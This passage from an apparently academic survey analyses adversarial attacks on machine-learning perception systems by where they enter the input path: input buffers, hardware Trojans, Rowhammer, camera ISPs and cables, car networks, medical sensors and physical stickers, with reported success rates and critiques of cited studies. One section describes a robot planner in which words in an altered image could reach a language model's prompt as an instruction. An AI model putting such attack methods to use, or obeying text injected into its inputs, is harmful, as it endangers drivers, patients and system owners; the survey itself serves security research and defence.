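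The final defence makes the preprocessing depend on a secret key. Before the model reads a file, one round of the AES encryption algorithm scrambles its bytes in blocks of 16, and the model learns to classify the scrambled data. An attacker without the key cannot predict how changing a byte will alter the model's input. Attacks built using 512 substitute models, each with its own key, succeeded only about 20% of the time even when they changed 50 bytes. Scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed the defence in Gmail. More rounds of encryption would hide the data better, but they make the classifier much less accurate.

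Much of the difference between these secrets comes from how many plausible alternatives each one has. An attacker can test a short list of common resizes one by one and cover the possible segment positions with a few thousand models, but there are far too many keys for either approach. Training 512 models with different keys resembles EOT, which averages over random resizes, but a change that works for many resizes is easier to find than one that works for many keys.

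Even a secret key protects only against attackers who have to work from substitutes. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who obtained the deployed model and its key could attack it directly, and that one with enough queries could search for working changes without the key. Changing many bytes at random can also fool the defended model, and an attacker may be free to do that because nobody checks whether the bytes of a malware file look natural.

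## Writing to filtered data or the input buffer

An attacker who writes directly to filtered data bypasses preprocessing but needs access to the machine that runs the model. Manipulated hardware or software with enough privileges can reach the data, although Khalid and colleagues said in 2018 that the attack requires manipulating the hardware.

### In transit and in the buffer

A camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds to filter each frame, store it in the input buffer and run the model on it. The model often runs on an accelerator, a chip built for neural-network arithmetic.

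An attacker who changes the filter's output in transit has no timing problem, because the program that fills the buffer alters each frame before handing it over.

To change the buffer's contents from outside that program, an attacker has to find the buffer's address, wait for the filtered frame to arrive and finish writing before the model reads it. If the attacker writes too early, the new frame overwrites the change. If the attacker writes too late, the model has already read the unaltered frame. A write that overlaps with the read may give the model a mixture of altered and unaltered rows.

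An attacker can also change the image between the buffer and the model. A corrupted memory controller, the circuit that passes data between memory and the processor, can return altered values when the accelerator requests the image. The buffer still holds the clean image, so a program that compared the buffer with the filter's output would find no difference.

The short interval also leaves little time to run an attack such as PGD on each image. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because it is a single pattern, computed in advance, that fools a model on most images. *TOG* (2020), a paper on attacking object detectors, reports that applying one to live images takes almost no time.

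### Malicious software and connected devices

Sadi, Talukder and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, assume that malware has administrator rights on the host, so it can open another program's memory and change any byte of it. However, adding a pattern to a 224-by-224-pixel colour image takes 150,528 additions, and Sadi and colleagues worry that this extra work on the main processor would raise an alarm.

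The malware uses the accelerator to add the pattern to the image. It places each row of the pattern next to the corresponding row of the image in memory, then changes the network's first layer so that every row of filter weights appears twice and the filter moves down two rows at a time. Suppose one column of the filter has weights 2 and −1, the image values are 5 and 3, and the pattern values are 0.1 and −0.2. Adding the pattern first gives 2 × 5.1 − 2.8 = 7.4. Interleaving the rows gives 2 × 5 + 2 × 0.1 − 3 + 0.2, which is also 7.4.

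A single pattern, limited to 5% of the images' maximum magnitude, changed the labels that four older networks gave to 84.2% to 90.8% of 50,000 photographs, depending on the network. Random noise of the same size reduced accuracy only slightly. The evidence that an attacker could get the necessary access is much weaker. Sadi and colleagues simulated the accelerator, altered its machine code with a script that already had administrator rights, and assumed that real malware could do the same.

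Network cards, graphics cards and some other devices can read and write main memory without going through the processor, which is called direct memory access. In principle, a malicious device can change any byte in the memory that the system lets it reach. At one gigabyte per second, it could overwrite a 150,528-byte image in 0.15 milliseconds. Finding the buffer and timing the write are harder, and memory protection may block access to the buffer altogether.

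The same kinds of access also allow attacks on the model itself. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes malware that searches a program's memory for the network's weights and overwrites them. Weights stay in place between frames, so one write can affect every later decision, whereas an attacker who writes to the input buffer must repeat the write for each frame.

### Trojans in the chip

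A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit that someone adds to a chip during design or manufacture. It has a trigger, which detects when to act, and a payload, which does the damage. Companies that build accelerators often buy parts of the design from other firms or outsource the work, so the attacker may be a supplier.

In *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures*, Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan (2019) consider a contractor who turns a trained network into a circuit. The contractor runs 100 validation images through the design and notes which values rarely occur in one of the later layers. When a live image produces one of these values, a Trojan in the circuit replaces the next image with a stored one and then resets itself. It triggered 20 times on 1,000 test images. The attacker controls every pixel of the replacement but has little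 control over which image it replaces. Odetola and colleagues do not report how often the replacement led to a wrong answer.

*Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) places a Trojan in the memory controller and assumes the attacker knows little about the model. The input image makes up less than 1% of what the accelerator reads. To find it in the stream of read and write requests, the Trojan compares the ratio of reads to writes in successive layers. A network's last layer usually has a high ratio because it reads many weights and writes few results, so when the ratio drops by a factor of more than 2,000 from one layer to the next, the Trojan treats the following reads as a new image.

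The Trojan then looks for a trigger picture, a fractal whose parts resemble one another. In one test, Hu and colleagues cropped trigger pictures from 900 by 900 pixels to 256 by 256, and the Trojan still recognised about 89% of them. The attack acts at two points on the input path. Only the trigger picture has to survive preprocessing, because the Trojan adds the payload afterwards.

For a targeted attack, the payload inserts a 16-by-16-pixel patch and sets the data around it to zero. Patches computed on four networks produced the chosen label more than 80% of the time on those networks and more than 60% of the time on four others. When the surrounding data was left unchanged, the same patches succeeded less than 2% of the time.

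The same controller can corrupt feature maps, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. Setting 30% of this data to zero in the convolutional layers cut ResNet34's accuracy by 95%. This change happens after the model's input, so it falls outside the three positions in *FAdeML*. The attack in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) also falls outside them, because it alters neurons in a network's fifth hidden layer, 0.03% of them on average.

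### Induced memory faults

Rowhammer lets an attacker change memory without permission to write to it. Repeatedly accessing one row of memory cells can disturb neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) describes this as the ability to write single bits at specific locations. According to *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023), researchers who attack neural networks this way mainly target the weights.

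The input buffer is a worse target because its contents change quickly. The attacker has to flip a bit before the memory refreshes its cells, typically every 64 milliseconds. At 30 frames a second, the buffer may receive a new image even sooner. Sadi and colleagues add that some memory chips are not vulnerable, and that the attacker must first learn the chip's physical layout.

Rowhammer is also poorly suited to making subtle changes across thousands of pixels. One flipped bit changes an 8-bit pixel by 1 to 128 levels. If the buffer holds 32-bit floating-point numbers, flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A value that large would probably disrupt the model, but the attacker would find it hard to make the model output a chosen label.

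Someone with equipment near the hardware can also cause faults in memory and processing circuits. In their 2021 paper, Khalid and colleagues list voltage changes, electromagnetic interference and heavy-ion radiation as ways to do this.

### Why make a small change?

An attacker who can write to the buffer could put a picture of a different sign there or change the model's answer directly, so a carefully computed perturbation seems unnecessary. Odetola and colleagues' Trojan supports this argument, since it swaps in a whole image and adds less than 0.03% to the processing time.

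That Trojan only had to store very small images, though. A colour image from CIFAR-10, one of the two datasets they used, has 3,072 values, and one of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many. Hu and colleagues estimate that storing the larger image would take 0.085 square millimetres of chip, about 40 times the area of their entire targeted Trojan. They tried storing a smaller picture, placing it in the middle of the frame and filling the rest with zeros, but at 32 by 32 pixels the attack almost never worked. A circuit that enlarged the picture to fill the frame might have done better, but they didn't test one.

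Attacking the input can also be easier for an attacker with limited knowledge. Changing the model's answer directly requires knowing which output stands for which class, but Hu and colleagues showed that a patch can work on several models without that information.

Neither argument helps much with malware that has administrator rights. Such malware can access all of the computer's memory, and Sadi and colleagues' version already rewrites part of the model's code, so it could make the model return any answer.

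An attacker may still prefer a small change to avoid being noticed. A replacement image has to be consistent with earlier frames and with what other sensors detect. *A Study on Smart Online Frame Forging Attacks against Video Surveillance System* (2019) describes an attack that replaces a camera's live feed with recorded video, and notes that daytime footage would reveal the attack at night. Changing only how a car's model classifies one sign leaves the road, pedestrians and weather in the image unchanged.

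A faint pattern helps the attacker only if a person or a program checks the altered data. Sadi and colleagues argue that their attack evades detectors that inspect images at the source, because it adds the pattern later. Replacing the whole image at that point would evade those detectors too. A faint pattern also doesn't hide the attack's effects, since a car that misread more than 80% of its images would attract attention however small the changes to the pixels were.

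### The buffer as a place to test

Researchers can write to a model's input without breaking into a system, so this threat model is useful for testing. Many evaluations assume it without saying so. For example, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* defines an untargeted attack with no term for preprocessing, so the definition describes an attacker who writes to filtered data, even if the reader is thinking of a sticker or an uploaded photograph.

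A more recent benchmark, *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025), does state the attacker's position in the input path. It tests systems that recognise people's activities or identities from how their bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals. The input is channel state information (CSI), which measures how the signal changes between transmitter and receiver at many frequencies. An attacker could transmit an interfering radio signal or compromise the device with malware or a hardware Trojan.

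Attacks such as PGD cannot compute gradients through the receiver's gain control and synchronisation. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes therefore alter the data after the receiver has extracted it and before it enters the model. They say this gives "a strict mathematical upper bound" on the disruption an attacker could cause.

They tested five kinds of network on four datasets, two for each task, using an adaptive version of PGD with 100 steps and five random restarts. The perturbation's ℓ2 norm could be 1%, 10%, 32% or 56% of the input's. In the "constrained" runs, the perturbation also had to vary smoothly over time and frequency and match the correlations between antennas, as a real radio disturbance would. The table gives success rates averaged over all networks and perturbation sizes.

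| Task and dataset | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Activity, NTU-Fi (laboratory) | 53.5% | 27.1% |
| Activity, CSI-Bench (homes and offices) | 75.4% | 19.3% |
| Identity, NTU-Fi | 8.2% | 7.0% |
| Identity, CSI-Bench | 2.2% | 5.4% |

Universal perturbations also worked on activity recognition. With a budget of 32% and no physical constraints, a single pattern succeeded 59.1% of the time on NTU-Fi and 72.3% on CSI-Bench.

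These results do not establish an upper bound for a radio attacker. The study starts from preprocessed data, so it meets the first of the three conditions set out earlier for such a bound.

The second requires a budget large enough to cover the attacker's change after processing. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes do not calculate how much the receiver and the preprocessing can amplify a change. Their preprocessing includes normalisation, which subtracts the mean at each frequency and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the amplitudes at one frequency have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Adding 0.1 to each amplitude changes it by about 1%. After normalisation, the change is 0.2 and typical values have a size of about 1, so the change is about 20%. A test with a 1% budget on the normalised data would not cover it.

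The third condition requires the test to find the worst perturbation or prove a limit on it, and the table shows that the search did not find the worst one. Every constrained perturbation also satisfies the unconstrained budget, so the best unconstrained attack must do at least as well as the best constrained one. On CSI-Bench identification, the unconstrained attack that the search found did worse than the constrained one, with 2.2% against 5.4%.

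They calculate certificates for models trained with one of their defences, but the certificates cover smaller changes than the attacks made. For activity recognition on NTU-Fi, certified accuracy was 82.1% and accuracy under attack was 28.6%, which would be impossible if the certificates covered every change the attack was allowed to make.

An upper bound also has to be measured with the same goal as the attacker it covers. The activity tests counted any wrong answer as a success, but the identification tests required a particular wrong person. The identification results therefore set no limit on the success of an attacker who only wants to avoid recognition. This difference may also explain part of why identification appeared resistant.

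Gopalakrishnan and Hailes acknowledge that their physical constraints are an approximation they have not checked against real radio attacks. Success rates were lower in the constrained runs, so unconstrained tests plausibly exaggerate the danger from radio signals, but these runs do not measure by how much. If an attacker has compromised the device, the unconstrained results apply directly and give a lower bound on what the attacker could achieve with the same budget.

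## Altering captured data before it is filtered

An attacker who writes to the input buffer needs access to the computer that runs the model. Captured data also travels outside that computer, for example over a camera cable, a car's internal network or the wireless link between a medical sensor and a phone. An attacker with access to one of these connections can still set exact digital values, but the change then has to survive preprocessing.

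### Perturbing raw images

Phan and colleagues attacked an image classifier by altering the raw data that enters a camera's image signal processor (ISP), the earliest digital point on the input path. An attacker at this point controls only one value per pixel, while the model receives three. Suppose the ISP uses bilinear demosaicing, which fills in missing colours by averaging the nearest samples. Raising one red sample by 0.1 then raises the red value by 0.1 at that pixel, by 0.05 at the four pixels next to it and by 0.025 at the four diagonal ones. The attacker cannot change the red value at just one of these nine pixels. Later steps such as sharpening, tone mapping and denoising alter the pattern again, and a hardware ISP does not supply gradients for any of these steps.

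Phan and colleagues get a gradient from a differentiable proxy, a neural network that learns to imitate the ISP. They pass raw photographs through the real ISP, record the finished pictures and train the network to reproduce them. Its first layer demosaics the image, and the rest is a U-Net, a common design for turning one image into another. Write P̂ for the proxy, f for the classifier, y* for the wrong label the attacker wants and L for the loss. Each step of projected gradient descent (PGD) is then

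δ ← δ − α · sign(∇_δ L(f(P̂(x + δ)), y*)).

A proxy can closely match an ISP's output and still give bad gradients. Suppose an ISP returns each value x unchanged, while its proxy returns x + 0.001 sin(2000x). The two outputs never differ by more than 0.001, but the ISP's slope is always 1, while the proxy's varies between −1 and 3. Where the proxy's slope is negative, an attacker who relies on it changes the pixel in the wrong direction.

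Phan and colleagues found that their first proxy closely resembled the real ISP, but attacks computed on it often failed. They therefore retrained it around the images they wanted to attack:

1. Use the proxy to compute perturbations of various sizes for each image, aimed at random labels.
2. Pass the perturbed raw images through the real ISP and record the results.
3. Retrain the proxy on these pairs.

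This "local" proxy learns how the ISP processes adversarial patterns, which ordinary photographs do not contain. BPDA runs the real ISP at every step, whereas this attack needs it only to collect examples and check the result, so the proxy's errors matter more. The attacker needs the classifier's parameters and a way to feed raw images into an ISP of the same kind and read its output. Owning the same camera may provide this access if its hardware allows it.

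### Fooling one camera and sparing others

A raw image can be adversarial for one ISP and harmless for another, even if the same classifier follows both. To produce such images deliberately, Phan and colleagues minimise

L(f(P̂(x + δ)), y*) + Σᵢ L(f(P̂ᵢ(x + δ)), f(Pᵢ(x))).

The first term shrinks as the prediction of the classifier behind the chosen ISP moves towards the wrong label. The sum has one term for each ISP that the attacker wants to leave unaffected, and each of these terms shrinks as the prediction for the altered image approaches the prediction for the clean one. The formula penalises changes to these predictions rather than forbidding them, because an attacker who allowed no change might find no perturbation that fooled the classifier behind the chosen ISP. If an investigator later ran the altered data through a different ISP, the classifier would probably give the right answer.

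Phan and colleagues showed 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, on a monitor and captured them with a camera. They then added the perturbations to the raw files and passed the files through two hardware ISPs and two simple software ones. A ResNet-101 network then classified the resized images. The table gives the share of images for which the attack produced the chosen wrong label, and the range of error rates it caused on the other three ISPs.

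| ISP under attack | Ordinary attack: success | Errors on other ISPs | Camera-specific attack: success | Errors on other ISPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 (hardware) | 93.5% | 28.4–39.7% | 92.2% | 0–4.3% |
| ARM Mali C71 (hardware) | 94.4% | 14.5–34.3% | 93.8% | 0–4.8% |
| Demosaicing and smoothing (software) | 97.3% | 18.9–94.3% | 97.3% | 0–4.7% |
| Demosaicing only (software) | 98.2% | 23.3–40.4% | 98.2% | 0–4.8% |

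An attack succeeded on its target ISP only if it produced one particular wrong label, while any wrong label counted as an error on the other ISPs, so the attacks were even more specific to one camera than the percentages suggest. The two software ISPs differ by a single smoothing step, and 94.3% of ordinary attacks on the one with smoothing also fooled the one without. Camera-specific attacks reduced this to zero. All the remaining errors occurred on the hardware ISPs, probably because the software ISPs have exact gradients, while the attacker has to approximate the hardware.

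Phan and colleagues also report a figure of more than 87%, which appears to use a stricter measure. An attack succeeds on that measure only if the other ISPs keep their labels and their confidence changes by less than 0.15.

The paper calls this a physical attack, but the monitor showed clean photographs and the perturbation was added entirely digitally. The attacker had each complete raw image before computing its perturbation and could take 30 PGD steps, which a live video stream would not allow time for. A monitor also has a much narrower brightness range than a sunlit street, so the ISPs' tone mapping had less range to compress than it would in a moving car. The results are strong evidence that a perturbation can survive a hardware ISP, but they do not show that an attacker could deliver one on the road.

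An attacker who has only a finished picture can simulate the raw stage. *ISPCloak* (2026) describes a way to make fake images pass deepfake detectors. A learned, invertible ISP turns the picture back into raw data, and the attack adds sensor-like noise, part of which grows with brightness. The same ISP then converts the data into a colour image. Demosaicing and the later steps spread the noise across neighbouring pixels and colours, as they would in a real camera, so the picture appears to carry a camera's fingerprint. The attacker does not need access to a camera, and the uploaded file only has to survive whatever processing the detection service applies.

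### Intercepting the camera's cable

An attacker can change live data on the link between a camera and a computer. This data may already be partly processed, because many image sensors correct defective pixels, crop, tone-map or denoise on the chip itself (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024, *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*). A change made on the link comes after those steps but still has to pass through the image signal processor (ISP).

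The altered image can also affect later ones, because the computer often uses finished images to adjust the camera's exposure and gain. For example, if an attacker brightened every frame, the computer might make the camera darken the next ones. Kühr and colleagues reviewed 42 papers on the security of this path and described only one that injected image data into the connection between the camera and the next device.

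Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, intercepted images between a USB camera and the computer running an object detector. A small device, which appears to the computer as an ordinary camera, adds a perturbation to each frame and passes it on. The attacker does not need to break into the computer's operating system.

The device adds the same universal perturbation to every frame. The attacker computes it by running PGD over a set of sample images, using the detector's parameters. An object detector proposes thousands of boxes, each with a confidence that it contains an object and a probability for each class. The attack multiplies each confidence by the class probabilities and maximises the sum of these products to make the detector report objects that are not there. Minimising the same sum makes the detector miss real objects.

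Wu and colleagues computed one pattern from a 30-second drive on a simulated map and tested it on that map and six others. The detector output an average of 346 boxes per frame on the first map and between 25 and 100 on the others. At most 11.2% of the boxes on any map matched those the detector found without the attack. A pattern from TOG, an earlier attack on object detectors, produced only 0.7 to 3.2 boxes per frame with the same budget. Much of the improvement came from reducing the step size during the computation, which stopped successive steps from cancelling each other out.

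These figures come from simulated driving images, and Wu and colleagues do not report a success rate for perturbations sent through the physical device. They computed the pattern at the detector's input size. If the camera sends frames of another size, the pattern must still work after resizing, which the tests do not measure. USB cameras usually contain their own ISP, so a change made on this cable normally comes after demosaicing and is easier to preserve than a change to raw data. Dozens of imaginary objects would disable a detector but also make the attack obvious.

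The same paper includes a version that computes a new perturbation for each frame. It ran at 12.4 frames per second on a powerful graphics card, slightly faster than the 10 frames per second of the test videos. A small device on a cable would be much slower. Reusing the previous frame's perturbation and improving it by one step would reduce the work, since consecutive frames look alike. Wu and colleagues also point out that a camera manufacturer could build the pattern into its product, so nobody would need to tamper with a cable.

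Liu, He and colleagues (2023), in *A practical man-in-the-middle attack on deep learning edge device*, attacked the MIPI link between a device's sensor and its ISP. Earlier attacks had added perturbations to stored images, and they wanted to perturb live ones. According to Wu and colleagues, Liu's team used a reprogrammable chip to insert strips into the image and chose the strips by a search that did not need the classifier's parameters. The hardware could insert only strips of a single colour.

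That limit rules out the fine, many-coloured patterns that PGD produces, but it may matter less than it seems. A strip changes long runs of neighbouring pixels in the same way, so averaging and demosaicing should weaken it less than they would pixel-level noise.

### Why the link accepts substituted video

*Signing Right Away* explains that the standard MIPI camera link sends pixel data without encryption or authentication. The receiving chip can check the data's format but not its source. It also receives no authentication code that would reveal a changed pixel, and no protected counter that would reveal a replayed frame. The chip therefore cannot distinguish substituted video in the right format from video sent by the sensor.

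Every stage after the link also treats the substituted image as genuine. An app that certifies which phone took a photograph, for example, will produce a valid certificate for the substituted image. The organisation behind the standard has published security extensions, mainly for cars, so the weakness applies to devices that do not use them. *Signing Right Away* proposes signing image data from the moment of capture, and stressing the danger strengthens the case for that proposal. The attack it describes also requires physical access, although electromagnetic interference can disturb some camera links from a distance.

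### Injecting frames over a car's network

A network attacker does not need to touch the camera. Peri and Wool, whose attacker has taken over a control unit on a car's internal network, tested three ways of inserting a fake stop sign or red light into the video:

- **Full-frame injection** pauses the camera and sends prepared frames in its place.
- **Stripe injection** replaces a horizontal band of the frame.
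- **Patch injection** inserts only the sign or light and fills the rest of the band with a copy from the previous frame.

The stripe and patch attacks work because each frame travels in more than 260 pieces, and a forged piece that arrives before the genuine one ends up in the finished frame. An object detector reliably recognised an inserted stop sign once the forged band covered 135 of the frame's 1,216 rows, and a red light once it covered 65.

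The frames on this network are raw, so the forged part must match the layout of the sensor's colour mosaic and the width of the frame. If the width is off by two pixels, each row is shifted two pixels further than the one above, and the error grows to almost 270 pixels over 135 rows. In Peri and Wool's tests, stop signs with the wrong width came out slanted, some turned green, and the detector did not recognise them. Peri and Wool base a defence on this effect.

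If the forged data has the right layout, demosaicing turns it into a picture of a stop sign, just as it would with data from a real sign. The detector correctly labels this picture "stop sign", so the attacker doesn't need the detector's parameters or a carefully computed perturbation. This attack requires far less knowledge of the model than Phan and colleagues' attack, but anyone watching the video could see the change.

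Peri and Wool tested two detectors that compare consecutive frames, one by their colours and one by the movement of distinctive points. On a varied public set of driving videos, both detected full-frame injection well but did no better than chance on patches.

Peri and Wool estimate that the fake sign has to remain recognisable for about 2.6 to 5.25 seconds, or 52 to 105 consecutive frames at 20 frames per second, to stop a car. They ran an object detector on the altered video but did not test whether a car would brake. They assumed that the driver-assistance system would respond to the detector's output, and that it would act on a confident detection from one camera even if other sensors disagreed, because designers prefer an unnecessary stop to a missed hazard. A system that required agreement between sensors would be harder to fool by altering one camera's data.

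### Robots that take plans from a language model

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) analyses a ground robot that uses a language model to plan its movements. The robot sends sensor data by radio to a nearby server. The server turns the images in this data into a description of the scene and puts it into a prompt for a language model in the cloud, which returns a plan. The server converts the plan into commands for the robot.

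An attacker could alter captured data at three points in this system. Someone with sustained physical access could place a device between the robot's camera and its onboard computer, as Liu and colleagues did with their MIPI camera, without software privileges. Someone within radio range could change sensor data on its way to the server. An attacker could also target the feed from a separate camera that watches the workspace, by modifying it in transit or replacing it with another video source. All three changes have to survive the server's preprocessing, and a change inside the robot also has to survive the robot's own.

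In all three cases, the change affects the plan only if it alters the scene description generated from the image. A perturbation that shifts the image slightly may leave that description the same. But if the image contains written words, the server's software may copy them into the description, and the language model may treat them as an instruction. An altered image could therefore change everything the robot does next, whereas a sign classifier can only return a wrong label.

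Nagaraja and colleagues find that no component of their model system independently checks whether a plan is safe before the robot carries it out. They built the model to identify threats and did not attack a working robot. They expect the importance of each threat to vary between machines. For example, physical tampering is less practical on a drone, but a drone's radio link is more exposed because it covers a longer distance.

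### Medical and motion sensors

A glucose monitor captures a few numbers instead of an image. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which a sensor sends readings to a phone app, which forwards them to a model in the cloud. The model predicts future values, and the app uses the prediction to recommend an action for the patient to approve, such as a dose of insulin. The attacker can change readings between the sensor and the app, perhaps through a weakness in the wireless connection or malware on a device along the way. Elnawawy and colleagues simulated this attack on existing patient records and did not break into a real device.

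The perturbation budget depends partly on what looks medically plausible. Altered glucose readings had to stay between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient and between 180 and 499 after a meal. In two hospital datasets, the attacker kept the altered pacemaker rate between 150 and 200 beats per minute and the altered heart rate between 120 and 140. The attacker can also read the other data on the phone, and so can choose a false heart rate that fits the patient's blood pressure.

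Within these ranges, a true glucose reading of 90 could become 250, and no blurring or resizing follows that might weaken the change. The attack counted as successful when the model placed a normal reading in the high range, which begins at 125 for a fasting patient. The altered readings were already in that range, so a model that predicts high glucose from them may be working correctly, and the fault is in the data, as with the fake stop sign. A patient who followed the resulting advice could take unneeded insulin and develop dangerously low blood sugar.

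Among the 12 people with diabetes, the attack almost always succeeded on two and was least effective on two others. Normal variation in some patients' readings also hid the attack from an anomaly detector, a program that checks for unusual readings before they reach the model. One patient's glucose often exceeded 130 without any attack, and the detector missed many of the false readings in that record.

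As a remedy, Elnawawy and colleagues train the detector only on data from the patients whom the attack affects least, including examples of attacks on them. This raised recall, the share of altered readings that the detector flags, compared with training on genuine data from all patients. The average relative increase was 16.2% for a black-box attack and 3.93% for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For patients in the more vulnerable group, average recall over all the datasets, attacks and detectors rose from 0.65 to 0.71, so the improved detectors still missed more than a quarter of the altered readings on average.

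The detectors also raised false alarms. Under FGSM, precision for one type of detector fell from 0.60 to 0.39, so about six in ten of its alarms were for genuine readings. Several detectors set their alarm threshold at the median score of their training data. A detector trained only on genuine readings would then flag about half of them, far too many for a patient to check. The attacker in these tests did not know that a detector existed. An attacker who did know could choose readings that the detector would be less likely to flag.

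The attack in Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, makes smaller changes to a similar path. A phone or watch records movement and sends it to a cloud service that identifies people by the way they walk. Before the data leaves the device, a small network adds a perturbation δ that it computes separately for each recording. The network trains on the loss

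L(C(x + δ), y*) + λ‖δ‖²,

where C is the cloud classifier and y* is the identity the attacker wants. The first term rewards a successful impersonation and the second keeps the change small. An attacker could use this to pass as an authorised user.

Chathoth and Lee call this a backdoor attack, but they leave the classifier unchanged, so it counts as evasion under the NIST definition. They also call it black-box because the attacker sees only the service's answers. But training the network by gradient descent requires a gradient through C, and a service that returns only labels does not provide one. A real attacker would have to estimate that gradient or train a substitute for the classifier.

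### Access and remaining processing

All these attackers change data after capture, but they need quite different access.

| Study | Access the attacker needs | Processing the change must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | A raw image before processing, a matching ISP and the classifier's parameters | The whole ISP, then resizing |
| Wu and colleagues | The camera's cable and the detector's parameters | Resizing and other steps on the computer |
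| Liu and colleagues | The link inside the device | The ISP and any later steps |
| Peri and Wool | A control unit on the car's network | Demosaicing and any later steps |
| Nagaraja and colleagues | The robot's camera link, its radio link or an external camera feed | Image processing and conversion into a scene description |
| Elnawawy and colleagues | Write access between sensor and app, and read access to the phone | An anomaly detector and possibly the patient's own judgement |
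| Chathoth and Lee | The data before it leaves the device, and the service's answers | Any processing by the cloud service |

An attacker who needs physical access can attack only one device at a time, while a flaw in a control unit or a wireless protocol could expose every product that shares it. In Chathoth and Lee's attack, the person who wants to pass as someone else owns and carries the phone or watch, and so already has the access the attack needs.

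Attackers on a live path also have less choice in how they alter the data. Wu and colleagues' device adds a fixed pattern, Liu and colleagues' inserts plain strips, and Peri and Wool's attacker pastes in a prepared sign. Only Phan and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each image through a hardware ISP, but they did so on stored files. A universal perturbation computed through a proxy of the ISP would be fast enough for a live link, but none of these studies tested one.

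## Changing the scene or disturbing the sensor

A pre-capture attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign has to be able to reach the sign, but needs no access to the car, its network or its software. The attacker has to prepare the pattern in advance and usually never sees the images the car's camera takes of it.

### What a pattern in the scene has to survive

A camera sees the same sign at many sizes. An object of width L at distance D covers about

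s = fL/D

pixels, where f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels, so halving the distance doubles the width. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, simulated stop signs between 30 and 416 pixels wide, the range in which their detector could recognise a clean one. On a sign 30 pixels wide, a sticker a tenth as wide as the sign covers three pixels, and the sensor cannot record detail much finer than a thirtieth of the sign's width.

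The camera also sees the sign from one side, because signs stand beside the road. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier studies for moving the camera straight towards the sign and turning the sign to imitate other angles. Sun and shade change the pattern's brightness and colour, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour the attacker's software might produce. Lens blur, exposure and noise then affect the captured image before it goes through everything in P. The attacker controls none of these steps, and several vary from one frame to the next.

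### From printed photographs to stickers on signs

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues showed that an adversarial pattern could still work after being printed and photographed. *Adversarial camera stickers* (Li, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) describes the dispute that followed, in which Lu and colleagues replied in 2017 that such attacks were not easy to carry out under realistic changes of view. A pattern computed for a single image may work at one distance and angle, but a moving camera soon changes both.

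Athalye and colleagues answered with expectation over transformation (EOT), the method from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, which reached a conference in 2018. Let t stand for one set of viewing conditions, such as a distance, an angle and a level of light, and let T be the distribution of conditions that the attacker expects. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

E_{t∼T}[ log p(y* | t(x + δ)) ],

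where p(y* | ·) is the model's probability for the wrong label y*, subject to a limit on how much the object may change. In practice, the attacker draws a batch of random conditions, averages the gradients over them and repeats.

The logarithm favours patterns that work under all conditions. Suppose one pattern gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 close up and 0.30 far away, while another gives it 0.60 at both distances. The first has the higher average probability, but the second has the higher average logarithm (−0.51 against −0.61), so EOT selects the second.

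Athalye and colleagues used the method to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier mistook for a rifle. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues designed stickers that made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Lu and colleagues objected again, because the stickers did not fool the leading object detectors, which must find a sign in a whole street scene before labeling it. The sticker method, RP2, later did better against a detector. According to Wang and colleagues, its designers reported hiding stop signs about 63.5% of the time at distances of up to 30 feet. Wang and colleagues measured 61.0% when they rebuilt the attack and tested it outdoors.

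The choice of T determines where a pattern works. When Wang and colleagues optimised RP2 for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide, the resulting pattern hid the sign 70.5% of the time in simulation, averaged over distances from 4 to 35 metres. Widening the range to 416 pixels lowered the average to 51.9%. The pattern for the wider range worked very close to the sign and beyond 25 metres, but hardly at all between 5 and 20 metres.

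Earlier attacks drew sizes uniformly from the chosen range, which does not match the sizes a camera records from a moving car. At constant speed, the camera takes the same number of frames over every metre of road, and a distant sign grows slowly in the image, so the number of frames at size s is proportional to 1/s². If a car approaches from 40 metres to 10 metres, the sign becomes four times as wide. Two thirds of the frames come from the first 20 metres, during which the sign only doubles in width, but uniform sampling would draw only a third of its sizes from that stretch.

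### Dots and light on the way to the sensor

An attacker can also leave the sign alone and change the light that reaches the sensor. Li and colleagues covered a camera's lens with a mostly transparent sticker that carried small coloured dots. A lens cannot focus on something that touches it, so each dot becomes a large, faint blur in the image. At a pixel with value x, a dot of colour γ produces

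(1 − α)x + αγ,

where α is the dot's opacity at that pixel, which falls off smoothly from the centre. With α = 0.3 and a dark dot of value 0.2, a bright pixel of 0.8 becomes 0.62, while a pixel of 0.2 does not change at all. The size of the perturbation therefore depends on the scene behind the dot.

The optics rule out the fine patterns that most digital attacks use. Li and colleagues therefore photographed real printed dots, fitted the formula to them and limited the attack to choosing the positions of up to ten dots and their colours from a set of ten. The same dots had to work on every image of a class, making them a universal perturbation. On video from a real camera, the dots produced the chosen wrong label about half the time over five pairs of classes (49.6% in the abstract, 52% in the introduction). In a simulated test on ImageNet photographs, they cut accuracy on street signs from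 64% to 18% and produced the chosen label 33% of the time, averaged over 50 target classes.

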